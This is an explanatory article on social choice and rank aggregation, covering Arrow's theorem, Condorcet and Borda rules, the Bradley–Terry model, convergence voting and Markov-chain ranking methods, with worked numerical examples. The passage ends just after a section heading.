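# Pairwise comparison and convergence voting: combining rankings into a consensus

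## What is a consensus ranking, and why is there no perfect way to find one?

A consensus ranking is a single ordering of options, from best to worst, that represents a group whose members rank those options differently. Hiring committees need one to draw up a shortlist, and search services need one to merge lists of web pages. AI developers need something similar when they use many people's comparisons of a chatbot's answers to train it towards one standard. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, offers many rules for producing a consensus ranking. These rules can give different rankings from the same votes, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of a short list of conditions that each seem mild.

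This problem doesn't arise with only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never drops a winner because a voter has moved it up. Grossi (2021) gives the proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, and three voters are enough to illustrate it. Suppose a rule picks Y although two of the three prefer X. If we swap the two names on every ballot, the rule must now pick X, which has only one supporter, because it treats the options alike. So X wins with one supporter but loses with two, which the last condition forbids.

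### Reading a profile pair by pair

A third option is enough to break this agreement, and a fourth makes the break easy to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* uses an example with 21 voters and four candidates. The full set of rankings that the voters submit is the profile:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
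| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Eight voters put A first, more than for any other candidate, so A wins under the plurality rule that most elections use. But the other 13 voters put A last. The pairwise matrix records more than first places. Each entry is the number of voters who prefer the candidate in the row to the candidate in the column, and the last two columns summarise each row.

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Borda score | Contests won |
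|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| B | 13 | – | 10 | 21 | 44 | 2 |
| C | 13 | 11 | – | 14 | 38 | 3 |
| D | 13 | 0 | 7 | – | 20 | 1 |

Candidate C beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. This makes C the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the 1780s that such a candidate should be elected. The Copeland rule extends the idea by ranking all the options by how many of these majority contests they win, which here gives C, B, D, A. Some versions of the rule, including the one in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012), also subtract the contests lost, but this doesn't change the ranking when no contest ends in a tie.

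Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda wanted the size of each victory to count. A candidate's Borda score is the total number of pairwise votes it receives against all the others, which is the sum of its row. With four candidates, the score is the same if every voter gives three points to their first choice, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last, because a voter who puts a candidate first prefers it to three others. Borda's ranking is B, C, A, D. Candidate B loses to C by one vote but still ranks first because all 21 voters prefer it to D.

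So plurality elects A, Borda elects B, and Copeland elects C. The two pairwise rules also differ at the bottom of their rankings. Borda places A above D, although 13 of the 21 voters prefer D to A. Philosophers and mathematicians still argue over which of the two men was right.

The matrix leaves out some of the information in the ballots. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, every pairwise contest ties one to one. The ballots B, A, C and C, A, B produce the same matrix, even though nobody ranks B first in the first case and nobody ranks A first in the second. A rule that uses only the matrix must treat the two cases the same, which is reasonable if pairwise support is what matters but a drawback if first places are.

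### When majorities go round in a circle

Condorcet also found that a Condorcet winner may not exist. If three voters have the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

Neither pairwise rule picks a winner here, because every option wins one contest and has a Borda score of 3. Any other rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must also produce a tie. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, we get the same three ballots, cast by different voters. A rule that picked A before the renaming would have to pick B afterward because it treats options alike, but it would also have to pick A again because the set of ballots is the same and it treats voters alike.

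How often this happens depends on the voters. If each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, an assumption known as impartial culture, an election with five candidates and seven voters produces a majority cycle 21.5 percent of the time. With five candidates, the figure rises to 25.1 percent as the number of voters grows without limit. It approaches 100 percent as the number of candidates grows. But real opinions are not spread so evenly, and some researchers regard impartial culture as the worst case. The political scientist Gerry Mackie reviewed the historical evidence and concluded that cycles have typically not occurred in actual elections. That evidence is incomplete, because ballots seldom record every pairwise comparison and researchers have to infer the missing ones. Michael Regenwetter and colleagues studied data from a variety of elections and found that plurality,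 Borda and Condorcet's approach agreed perfectly in many cases.

Cycles matter even when there is a Condorcet winner, because a cycle within a larger set of rankings can change who wins. Suppose one voter submits A, B, C and two submit B, A, C. Everyone puts C last, and B beats A by 2 to 1, so B is the Condorcet winner. Then add six voters, two for each ranking in the cycle above. These six votes put each option first, second and third twice, but they change the Condorcet winner to A, which now beats both B and C by 5 to 4. The Borda winner doesn't change. The original scores for A, B and C were 4, 5 and 0, and the new votes add 6 to each, so B stays ahead.

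The mathematician Donald Saari considers this kind of case the best argument against always electing the Condorcet winner, because a balanced cycle favours no candidate and adding one should not change the result. Defenders of Condorcet reply that A would beat any rival head-to-head in the full group of nine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both demands are attractive, but Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule can meet both.

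### Arrow's theorem

Borda and Condorcet each proposed a rule and then defended it. Arrow started from the other end, with properties that any acceptable rule ought to have, and asked which rules have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in what is now their standard form. In plain words:

- The rule works for every possible profile.
- It always produces an ordering of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
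- If every voter strictly prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose every strict preference becomes the group's, whatever the others submit.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. The third is a weak version of what economists call the Pareto condition. The stronger version requires the group to rank A above B whenever at least one person does and nobody ranks B above A. Any rule that meets the stronger version also meets the weaker one, so no rule can satisfy the stronger version together with the other four conditions.

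Each familiar rule therefore fails at least one condition. Comparing options pair by pair and following the majority satisfies every condition except the second, which fails when the majorities form a cycle. The Borda rule always yields an ordering but violates independence. For example, if one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, then A scores 7 and B scores 8. If the first voter now moves B to the bottom, B's score falls to 6 and A wins, although all three voters rank A and B exactly as they did before. The first voter wanted A to win, so has a motive to make this change. Borda is said to have answered that his scheme was meant for honest people. Copeland's rule also always produces an ordering and respects unanimity, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence too.

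Most of the argument about what the theorem means is about this last condition. One defence is that a rule that lets views about C and D affect the contest between A and B gives voters an opportunity to manipulate the result by misreporting those views, as in the example. Mackie objects that "irrelevant" is a loaded word. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would require the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and was a relevant alternative. The objection has some merit, because a voter who ranks B directly below A gives different information from one who puts two others between them, and independence forbids any use of that difference.

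The theorem also applies only to rules that use nothing but rankings and must handle any combination of them. Both restrictions can be relaxed. Duncan Black showed that when the options lie along a line, such as the cost of a project, and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point, an odd number of voters never produces a cycle. The median voter's favourite option then wins. If voters give grades such as "good" or "poor" instead of rankings, ordering the options by their median grade satisfies all five conditions in adapted form, provided that people mean roughly the same thing by the grades. Numerical measures of how much each person gains from an option also help, but Amartya Sen proved that they do so only if one person's numbers are comparable with another's.

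### Pairwise contests and nearest outcomes

Since every rule involves a trade-off, it matters how a rule is built. One approach derives the ranking from the pairwise matrix, as Borda and Copeland do. *Convergence Voting* (Bana, Jamroga and colleagues, 2021) proposes another rule of this kind. The rule turns the matrix into a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one, and scores each option by the share of time the process spends on it in the long run.

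The other approach measures the distance between rankings and looks for the consensus closest to all the ballots. Contucci, Panizzi and colleagues (2014) reason in *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem* that each voter would like the consensus to be as close as possible to their own ballot, so a good method should minimise the sum of those distances. One natural distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. In the 21-voter profile, the total distance from the ballots is 41 for the Copeland ranking C, B, D, A and 47 for the Borda ranking B, C, A, D. No ranking has a smaller total than Copeland's, because it agrees with the majority on every pair.

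The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest such contradictions, belongs to both approaches because it is based on a distance that can be computed from the pairwise matrix alone. The two approaches can also give similar results in practice. Contucci and colleagues converted 24,921 people's ratings of five jokes into rankings and searched for the consensus ranking nearest to them. In the ranking they found, jokes D and E tied for first, followed by C, B and A. Copeland's rule and two other pairwise methods put E ahead of D but otherwise gave the same order.

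### Estimating a true order or settling a disagreement

The same voting rule can serve different purposes. Conitzer and Sandholm distinguish two views of voting. In the first, voters disagree because they want different things, and the purpose of the vote is to find a compromise that serves them well. In the second, some options really are better than others, each vote is a noisy report of which ones are better, and the purpose is to recover the truth.

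For two options, the second view leads back to majority rule. Suppose each of three voters identifies the better option with probability 2/3, independently of the others, and two of them name A. The probability of exactly those ballots is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27, if A is better and 2/27 if B is better, so A is the better guess. The majority of three is right with probability 20/27, about 74 percent, compared with 67 percent for a single voter. As the group grows, this probability approaches 1, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem depends heavily on the voters' independence, since people who share a source of error will make the same mistakes.

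With more options, the best estimate depends on what we assume about voters' errors. Condorcet assumed that a voter gets each pair right with the same probability, above one half. Two centuries later, Peyton Young showed that the most likely true order is then the one with the fewest disagreements, which is Kemeny's, as *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) explains. But if there are three options and a voter places the truly best one first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7, the most likely best option is the Borda winner.

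Some rules fit no assumption of this type. Conitzer and Sandholm's test requires that if two separate groups of voters produce the same outcome, the combined group must produce it too. Copeland's rule fails this test as a way of picking a winner. In the nine-voter example above, B ties for first place among the six and wins outright among the three, but loses to A when they all vote together. This is a serious objection to using Copeland's rule to find the best option, but a much weaker one if the nine people merely want different things and are looking for a choice that no majority will overturn.

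The most widely used estimation model for pairwise data skips rankings and gives each option a hidden score. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of one option beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, in the form that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

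If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, A wins about 73 percent of their comparisons. A wins about 88 percent against an option with a score of 0. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

This is a strong assumption, and the 21-voter profile shows how it can go wrong. Candidate A loses by 13 to 8 against each of the other three. To match those results exactly, B, C and D would each need a score about 0.49 above A's, which would make their scores equal. But all 21 voters prefer B to D, so no set of scores can reproduce this matrix. Scores can't reproduce a cycle either, because each candidate's score would have to be higher than the next one's all the way around. Fitting the model to such data still produces scores, but they are a compromise between results that the model can't match all at once.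 Whoever fits the model has combined conflicting opinions by a particular rule, perhaps without intending to.

For this reason, Halpern and colleagues argue that the usual way of training AI systems on human comparisons is no longer just estimation when the people who supply the comparisons truly disagree. The method treats those people as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. This does little harm when most of them agree, but when they differ because of culture or conviction, collecting more comparisons only measures the split more precisely.

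The same calculation can be used to estimate a true ranking or to combine preferences. When every voter ranks every option without ties, convergence voting gives exactly the same scores as an older method, Rank Centrality, whose inventors wanted to estimate the real worth of goods or the real strength of players. Bana and colleagues say they want only to aggregate preferences well, whatever the options' objective qualities. A ballot may also express a value ranking, which records which options the voter judges better rather than which ones they want. It is then less clear whether the group is estimating a truth or settling a dispute.

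## How does convergence voting work?

In convergence voting, support flows between options at rates set by the pairwise matrix. The more voters prefer B to A, the faster support moves from A to B. The flow continues until every option gains as much as it loses, and an option's score is the share of support it then holds. Bana and colleagues took the idea from PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by the links between them.

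Their main example is a presidential election with three candidates and five million voters. Voters need not compare every pair, and three of the five blocs give only a single comparison:

| Voters | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 million | A over C over B |
| 1 million | B over A over C |
| 1 million | B over A |
| 1 million | C over B |
| 1 million | A over C |

The first step is to draw an arrow from each option to each other one and give it a weight, which is the number of voters who prefer the second option to the first. Two blocs prefer B to A, so the arrow from A to B has a weight of 2 million. These are all the weights, in millions:

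| | to A | to B | to C | Total leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| From B | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |
| From C | 3 | 1 | – | 4 |

The table is the pairwise matrix with its rows and columns swapped. It contains a Condorcet cycle because B beats A by 2 million to 1 million, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C by 3 million to none. Bana and colleagues consider A intuitively the strongest candidate because its victory is the largest.

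### Why the simplest calculation fails

A Markov chain uses probabilities, so the weights have to become fractions. The simplest way is to divide each weight by the total weight leaving the same option, which sends one third of B's support to A and two thirds to C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) compares the process to a glory-seeking sports fan. The fan starts with a random team and keeps switching to a team that has beaten the current one, choosing each in proportion to how often it has done so. A team's score is the share of time the fan spends supporting it.

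With two options, this calculation always gives a tie. Suppose 90 of 100 voters prefer A to B. The only arrow leaving A goes to B, so its probability is 1, even though only ten voters prefer B. The only arrow leaving B goes to A, so its probability is also 1. The fan therefore switches options at every step and spends half the time on each.

In the five-million-voter election, the calculation gives A 5/15, B 6/15 and C 4/15. B comes first because all of A's support moves to B at every step, even though only two million people prefer B to A. The division removes the difference between an option that loses few comparisons and one that loses many. In the same survey's example with five teams, E beats A but loses to B, C and D. E still ties with A for first place because it is the only team that has beaten A, so the fan always leaves A for E.

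A similar calculation works for web pages because, as *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments* (Slutzki and Volij, 2002) points out, a page loses nothing by linking to others, so there's no reason to penalize it for having many outgoing links. In a vote, however, each preference for a rival is a loss, and the score should fall as losses increase.

### Adding loops and solving for the scores

Bana and colleagues solve the problem by giving each option a loop, an arrow from the option to itself that represents support staying where it is. The loop's weight brings the option's total up to N, which is the same for all options. They set N to the number of voters times the number of rivals each option has. This is the largest weight that could leave an option, and it would occur only if every voter preferred every rival to that option.

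In the example, N is 5 million × 2, or 10 million, so the loops have weights of 8 million for A, 7 million for B and 6 million for C. Dividing everything by 10 million gives the probabilities. At each step A now keeps 80 percent of its support and sends 20 percent to B. In general, with $n$ voters, $m$ options and $w_{xy}$ voters who prefer $y$ to $x$, the probability of moving from $x$ to $y$ is

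$$P_{xy} = \frac{w_{xy}}{n(m-1)} \quad \text{for } x \neq y,$$

and the rest of the probability stays at $x$.

The scores are the stationary distribution, the shares that another step leaves unchanged. For each option, the support that leaves must equal the support that arrives. The loops drop out because support that stays put counts on neither side. If a, b and c are the scores of the three candidates, the balance equations are:

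$$2a = b + 3c, \qquad 3b = 2a + c, \qquad 4c = 2b$$

The third equation gives b = 2c. The first then becomes 2a = 5c, so a = 2.5c. These values also satisfy the second equation. The scores must add up to 1, so they are 5/11 for A, 4/11 for B and 2/11 for C, or about 45, 36 and 18 percent. In the two-option election, the balance equation is 10a = 90b, which gives A 90 percent and B 10 percent, the same as their shares of the vote.

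Candidate A finishes ahead of B despite losing to B by 2 to 1, because much of the support that moves from B to C then moves on to A. Three quarters of what leaves C goes to A and one quarter goes back to B. So B sends A 1 million directly and another 2 × 3/4, or 1.5 million, through C. The total flow is 2.5 million from B to A and 2 million from A to B, so the ratio of A's score to B's is 2.5 to 2. In general, removing any option and redirecting the flow that passes through it doesn't change the ratios between the remaining scores.

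Convergence voting can pick the option with the highest score as the winner, or divide the seats in a parliament in proportion to the scores. If A, B and C were parties competing for 110 seats, they would get 50, 40 and 20. Dividing the seats by first choices would give them 44, 44 and 22, because two million voters rank A first, two million rank B first and one million rank C first. When the shares don't come out as whole numbers, a method such as D'Hondt can round them.

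### Two interpretations of the scores

Bana and colleagues first describe the process as an imaginary negotiation. Support starts evenly divided among the options, and each voter controls an equal share of the support on every option. In each round, each voter splits their share on each option into equal pieces, one for each rival option. They move a piece to its rival if they prefer that rival, and otherwise leave it where it is.

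With three candidates there are two pieces. A voter who ranks A over C over B moves half of their part of B's support to A and half to C, moves half of their part of C's support to A, and leaves the support on A alone. Three million of the five million voters prefer A to C, and each moves half of their part of C's support to A. Together they move 30 percent of it, which is the probability in the Markov chain. The totals change quickly at first and then settle:

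| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 34.0% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 44.9% | 34.7% | 20.4% |
| 5 | 45.7% | 35.7% | 18.6% |
| 8 | 45.6% | 36.3% | 18.1% |
| Limit | 45.5% | 36.4% | 18.2% |

Bana and colleagues call the limit a consensus because another round of negotiation wouldn't change it, but the voters haven't come to agree. In each round, of every 110 units of support in the final state, A passes 10 to B and gets 4 back, B passes 8 to C and gets 2 back, and C passes 6 to A and gets none back. So 27 percent of all support still moves in every round, with a net flow of 6 units around the Condorcet cycle, and the totals are stable only because A, B and C each gain as much support as they lose.

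The result also depends on how the voters negotiate. If each voter moved all support to a single favourite, the scores would be the shares of first choices. If each voter moved straight to an ideal division of support, the scores would be the average of those ideals. Bana and colleagues prefer their version because it needs only comparisons. They criticise the Borda score for assuming that each step down a ballot represents the same difference in support, but their own rule makes a similar assumption. A voter who ranks A over B over C moves as much of C's support to A as to B, however much better A seems to them.

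The second interpretation is a series of challenges. The group picks a random option as its tentative winner. It then repeatedly picks a random challenger and a random voter, and the challenger becomes the tentative winner if that voter prefers it. If C is the tentative winner, A is the challenger half the time and the voter prefers A with probability 3/5, so A replaces C with probability 30 percent, as before. As the challenges continue, the share of time each option spends as tentative winner approaches its score.

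One random voter decides each challenge, so minorities have some influence and the size of each majority matters. Laslier and Laslier (2013), in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, describe an older process in which the majority winner of each pair takes over. Under that process, a Condorcet winner, such as C in the 21-voter profile from the previous section, would keep the position for good once it got there. Under convergence voting, C holds the position only 32 percent of the time and B holds it 40 percent, because ten of the 21 voters prefer B to C and any of them may be the one who decides.

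### An older reading as fair bets

The balance equations are much older than convergence voting. Slutzki and Volij trace them to work by Daniels in 1969 and by Moon and Pullman in 1970, and mention voters' preferences as one possible source of the numbers. They interpret the scores as the stakes in a set of fair bets. A bet on an option pays the loser's score whenever the option wins a comparison, and costs the option's own score whenever it loses one. The bets are fair if each breaks even over all the comparisons.

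In the election above, suppose the scores are 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. A bet on A collects 4 for each of A's 1 million wins over B and 2 for each of A's 3 million wins over C, for a total of 10 million. It pays 5 for each of A's 2 million losses, which is also 10 million.

Slutzki and Volij proved that, when support can travel from every option to every other, this is the only scoring method that meets three conditions:

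- If all options have the same number of wins and the same number of losses, they get equal scores.
- If an option's losses against every rival grow by some factor, its score relative to each rival falls by the same factor.
- If all options are level in the sense of the first condition, extra comparisons that split evenly between two of them leave all the scores equal.

The simplest calculation breaks the second condition because doubling all of an option's losses leaves the scores unchanged. Dividing each option's score by its losses fixes this. In the election, the uncorrected scores were in the ratio 5 : 6 : 4 and the losses were 2, 3 and 4 million, so the corrected scores are in the ratio 2.5 : 2 : 1, or 5 : 4 : 2.

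With this correction, E drops from joint first to third in the five-team tournament but still ranks above C, which is odd because C won two matches and E won only one. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (Csató, 2015) explains that the fair-bets method gives more weight to wins over strong opponents than to losses against weak ones, and E's one win was over the top team. Whether that is a fault depends on how much a win over a strong rival should count. Csató also describes a dual method that gives more weight to losses against weak opponents.

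### Does the process always settle?

Every finite Markov chain has at least one stationary distribution, but a chain may never reach it. For example, the sports fan with two teams to choose from alternates between them forever. The loops prevent such alternation because an option with a loop keeps some of its support from one round to the next. An option lacks a loop only if every voter prefers every rival to it, in which case it loses all its support in the first round and never regains any.

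If support can move from every option to every other, directly or through other options, there is exactly one stationary distribution. The scores are then all positive and don't depend on the starting point. Otherwise there may be several stationary distributions, so Bana and colleagues define the scores as the limit the process reaches when every option starts with equal support.

The choice of N doesn't affect the result, as long as N is large enough. Doubling N to 20 million in the example would halve every probability of moving, so the process would need about twice as many rounds. The balance equations would stay the same, because the factor 1/N appears on both sides and cancels.

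Solving the balance equations gives the scores without simulating the rounds. For $m$ options and $n$ voters, the work grows in proportion to $m^2 n + m^3$, where the first term is for counting the comparisons and the second is for solving the equations. With ten candidates and five million voters, each ballot involves at most 45 pairs and the equations are trivial for a computer, so almost all the work is counting.

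### Does a unanimous preference always count?

Bana and colleagues state as a theorem that if every voter prefers A to B, then A ranks above B. This is the third of Arrow's conditions. They assume that any voter who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The proof compares the flows into and out of A and B. For any third option C, everyone who prefers B to C must also prefer A to C, so the arrow from C to A is at least as heavy as the arrow from C to B. Everyone who prefers C to A must also prefer C to B, so the arrow from A to C is no heavier than the arrow from B to C. Between A and B, support flows only towards A. According to the proof, A therefore receives strictly more than B and gives up a strictly smaller fraction of what it has. The flows can balance only if A has the higher score.

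A single voter who ranks A over B over C refutes the theorem as stated. In the first round, C loses all its support, half to A and half to B. In every round, B loses half of its support to A, and A loses none. The shares of A, B and C go from 1/3 each to 2/3, 1/3 and 0, then to 5/6, 1/6 and 0, and approach 1, 0 and 0. In the limit, B and C tie, although the only voter prefers B to C. Bana and colleagues mention elsewhere in their paper that a lone voter's favourite gets a score of 1 and every other candidate gets 0, but they don't connect this with the theorem.

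The error in the proof is the claim that A's inflow is "strictly larger". The flow along an arrow is its weight times the score of the option it starts from. In the counterexample, the arrow from C to B has the full weight of the electorate, but C's score is zero, so nothing flows along it. B and C receive nothing and lose nothing, so the equations balance with their scores equal.

The missing assumption is that support can travel from every option to every other. All scores are then positive, and the argument holds. For example, suppose 99 voters rank A over B over C and one ranks B over C over A. All 100 prefer B to C. The one dissenting ranking lets some support flow out of A, so the scores are 98.0 percent for A, 1.5 percent for B and 0.5 percent for C.

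Without this assumption, the theorem can fail only when both options score zero, because the proof needs only the lower option's score to be positive. Convergence voting therefore never ranks an option above one that every voter prefers. But it can tie the two, which still violates Arrow's condition, and this can happen with any number of voters. If a million people all put A first, every other candidate scores zero, even if all million agree on the order of the rest.

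### Options that absorb all the support

An option is absorbing if support can enter it but never leave. A group of options can also be absorbing, in which case support can move between its members but never leave the group. If there is only one absorbing option or group, it ends up with all the support.

When every voter ranks every option, this happens only if all voters place the same option or group above all the others. Giving a unanimous favourite a score of 1 is reasonable for choosing a single winner. It is less useful for ranking the remaining options, and in a parliament it would give every seat to a party that everyone likes best, even if they prefer it only slightly.

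Incomplete ballots make absorption much easier. Suppose a fourth candidate, X, enters the five-million-voter election. One voter prefers X to A, and nobody else compares X with anyone. Support can now flow from A to X but never back, so X finishes with a score of 1 and the other three with 0. In effect, the rule treats missing comparisons as a lack of opposition. X would need more than 13 million rounds of negotiation to reach half of the support, but the final scores depend only on the limit.

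A common remedy is to set the absorbing options aside and run the process again on the others. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues call this the natural extension of ranking by Markov chains in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (2001). For the single voter above, it ranks A first, B second after another run, and C last. It also restores the unanimity theorem for consistent voters. If everyone prefers A to B, support can flow from B to A, so any absorbing group that contains B also contains A. A therefore leaves the process either before B or in the same run with a higher score.

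Farnoud, Touri and Milenkovic (2012) had to use this remedy in *Nonuniform Vote Aggregation Algorithms*, with a related chain designed to find only the best two of five candidates. All 11 voters had ranked candidate 2 first or second, so it absorbed all the probability. After it was removed, candidate 3 scored 0.364, candidate 1 scored 0.273, and candidates 4 and 5 scored 0.182 each. They describe absorbing options as a drawback of Markov chain methods in general.

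Running the process again fixes the ranking, but scores from separate runs have no common scale, so they can't be used for other purposes such as dividing the seats in a parliament. Rerunning also doesn't help with a candidate like X, who would still come first. Csató gives a similar example with five objects, in which one object wins its only comparison and the other four have a mixture of wins, losses and a draw. The extended method puts the unbeaten object first and ties the other four, because none of them can defeat it.

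### Groups of options that nobody compares

If no voter compares any option in one group with any option in another, no support can pass between the groups. Each group therefore keeps its starting total, which depends only on how many options it contains.

Suppose 100 voters compare only A and B, and 75 of them prefer A. Another 100 compare only C, D and E, and split evenly on every pair. A and B together start with two fifths of the support and keep it, so A scores 30 percent and B 10 percent, while C, D and E score 20 percent each. If D and E had never stood, A and B would have started with two thirds, and A would have scored 50 percent, even though no voter's opinion of A would have been different.

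Bana and colleagues consider the ranking from an even start reasonable here. Csató argues that putting all the options on a common scale seems arbitrary when no comparisons connect them. The example supports Csató. The scores within each group reflect votes, but A ranks above C only because of the number of candidates.

One or two people out of about 200 can decide how the two groups stand relative to each other by voting across the divide. If one person prefers C to A, support flows out of the first group and never returns, so A and B fall to zero and C, D and E get a third each. If a second person prefers A to C, the two arrows balance only when A and C have equal scores. Then A, C, D and E each score 23 percent and B scores 8 percent.

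Bana and colleagues think this is highly unlikely in a large election but warn that voters in a small one need to understand the risk. They suggest two safeguards. One is to ignore a pair until enough voters have compared it. This would stop a lone voter from draining a group, but it could cut the only links between two groups and make their totals depend on the number of candidates again. The other is to have each voter submit a single ranked list and to count any option missing from it as tied for last. Everyone who lists an option then compares it with all the others, so no groups remain separate, but leaving an option out counts against it.

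## What other methods reach a consensus in repeated steps?

In convergence voting, voters submit their ballots once and a calculation simulates the negotiation. Some older methods also run a Markov chain over fixed ballots, and they differ mainly in how they set the probability of moving from one option to another. In other methods, the participants change their opinions from round to round, so they may never agree, or may agree on an option that did badly at the start.

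### From web links to ranked lists

In PageRank, every web page is both a voter and a candidate. Farnoud and colleagues explain that a link counts as a vote for the page it leads to. A page's score is the share of time that an imaginary reader, clicking links at random, would spend on it. A page with a score of 12 percent and three links passes 4 percent to each page it links to, so a link from a high-scoring page is usually worth more than one from a low-scoring page.

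Dwork and colleagues used the same idea to merge results from different search engines. In February 2001 there were at least 24 general-purpose engines. None covered the whole web, and they routinely showed only their first few hundred results, so many pairs of pages never appeared on the same list. A Markov chain can still compare two such pages through other pages that appear on lists with each of them. It also accounts for the strength of the competition, so first place on a list of weak pages does little to raise a page's ranking.

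They proposed four chains, which choose the next page after the current page P in different ways:

- MC1 collects the pages at or above P on every list and picks one at random. A page counts once for each list it came from.
- MC2 picks a random list, then a random page at or above P on that list.
- MC3 picks a random list, then any page on it, and moves there only if the list ranks that page above P.
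- MC4 picks any page and moves there only if most of the lists that rank both pages put it above P.

When every ballot is complete, MC3 gives the same scores as convergence voting. For the 21-voter profile, the four chains produce these scores:

| Chain | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 21% | 34% | 31% | 14% |
| MC2 | 24% | 34% | 31% | 11% |
| MC3 | 17% | 40% | 32% | 10% |
| MC4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

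MC1, MC2 and MC3 all give the Borda ranking B, C, A, D. Candidate A does better under MC2 than under the other chains because its eight supporters all rank it first. When MC2 picks a ballot that has the current candidate in second place, it moves to the first-placed candidate half the time, while MC3 does so a quarter of the time. Dwork and colleagues consider MC2 the most representative of minority views. Under MC4, the chain eventually reaches candidate C and stays there because C wins every majority contest. Removing each winner in turn and rerunning the chain gives the Copeland ranking, C, B, D, A.

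If all options start with equal support and all ballots are complete, one step of MC3 gives exactly the Borda ranking, because an option's gain in the first round is proportional to its pairwise wins minus its losses. Convergence voting would therefore also give the Borda ranking if it stopped after one round. In later rounds, an option's gain also depends on how much support its defeated rivals hold.

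### Why Rank Centrality recovers true strengths

Dwork and colleagues had no guarantee of the quality of their chains' rankings. In *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) proved one for a very similar chain by assuming that the options have true strengths and that comparisons are noisy evidence of them.

Their chain uses only the share of comparisons each option wins within a pair. Let $a_{xy}$ be the share of comparisons between $x$ and $y$ that $y$ wins, and let $d$ be the largest number of rivals any option faces. The chain moves from $x$ to $y$ with probability $a_{xy}/d$ and stays at $x$ with the remaining probability.

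Now suppose that the Bradley–Terry model holds. If we write $w_x = e^{s_x}$ for the strength of an option with hidden score $s_x$, then $y$ beats $x$ with probability $w_y/(w_x + w_y)$. Suppose also that there are enough comparisons for the observed shares to match these probabilities. If each option holds support equal to its strength, the flow from $x$ to $y$ is

$$w_x \cdot \frac{1}{d} \cdot \frac{w_y}{w_x + w_y}.$$

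Swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves this expression unchanged, so the flow from $y$ to $x$ is the same. Since every pair balances, every option gains as much as it loses. The strengths, scaled to add up to 1, are therefore a stationary distribution. If the comparisons connect all the options, this is the only stationary distribution, and the chain recovers the true strengths.

For example, if A has strength 4 and B has strength 2, A wins two thirds of their comparisons. If we leave out the factor $1/d$, A sends B 4 × 1/3 and B sends A 2 × 2/3, which are equal. In a Condorcet cycle, these amounts cannot be equal for every pair.

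The proof depends on using the same divisor $d$ for every option. The version of MC3 that Negahban and colleagues tested divides by the number of rivals the current option faces. The same calculation then gives scores proportional to strength times number of rivals. An option with 20 rivals would score twice as high as an equally strong one with 10, however much data there was.

With limited data, the observed shares differ from the true probabilities. Negahban and colleagues bound the resulting error when the pairs are chosen at random. If there are $n$ options and each is compared $k$ times with each of about $r$ others, the relative error in the scores shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n/(kr)}$, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. The total number of comparisons needs to grow only slightly faster than $n \log n$. No method could do much better, because with fewer random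 pairs some options would probably have no comparisons linking them to the rest.

This result concerns growth rates, and its constants are very large. For 10,000 options whose strengths differ by at most a factor of two, it needs about 2.4 million comparisons per option to guarantee, with 99.9 percent probability, that the relative error is at most 71 percent.

Rank Centrality did far better in simulations. Negahban and colleagues simulated comparisons among 400 options whose strengths covered a tenfold range, comparing each with about 60 others. Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit the Bradley–Terry model, and its error kept falling as the number of comparisons per pair rose. The errors of Borda and the Dwork chains never fell to zero. But the data were generated from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives an advantage to methods designed for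 that model.

They also used a *Washington Post* poll that asked readers to compare 67 political entities and say which had had the worst year. When they deleted pairs at random, the rankings from Rank Centrality, maximum likelihood and MC2 changed less than those from Borda and the other three chains. This shows that the first three methods are more stable when data are missing, but not that they are more accurate, because nobody knows the correct ranking.

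### When only a few people compare a pair

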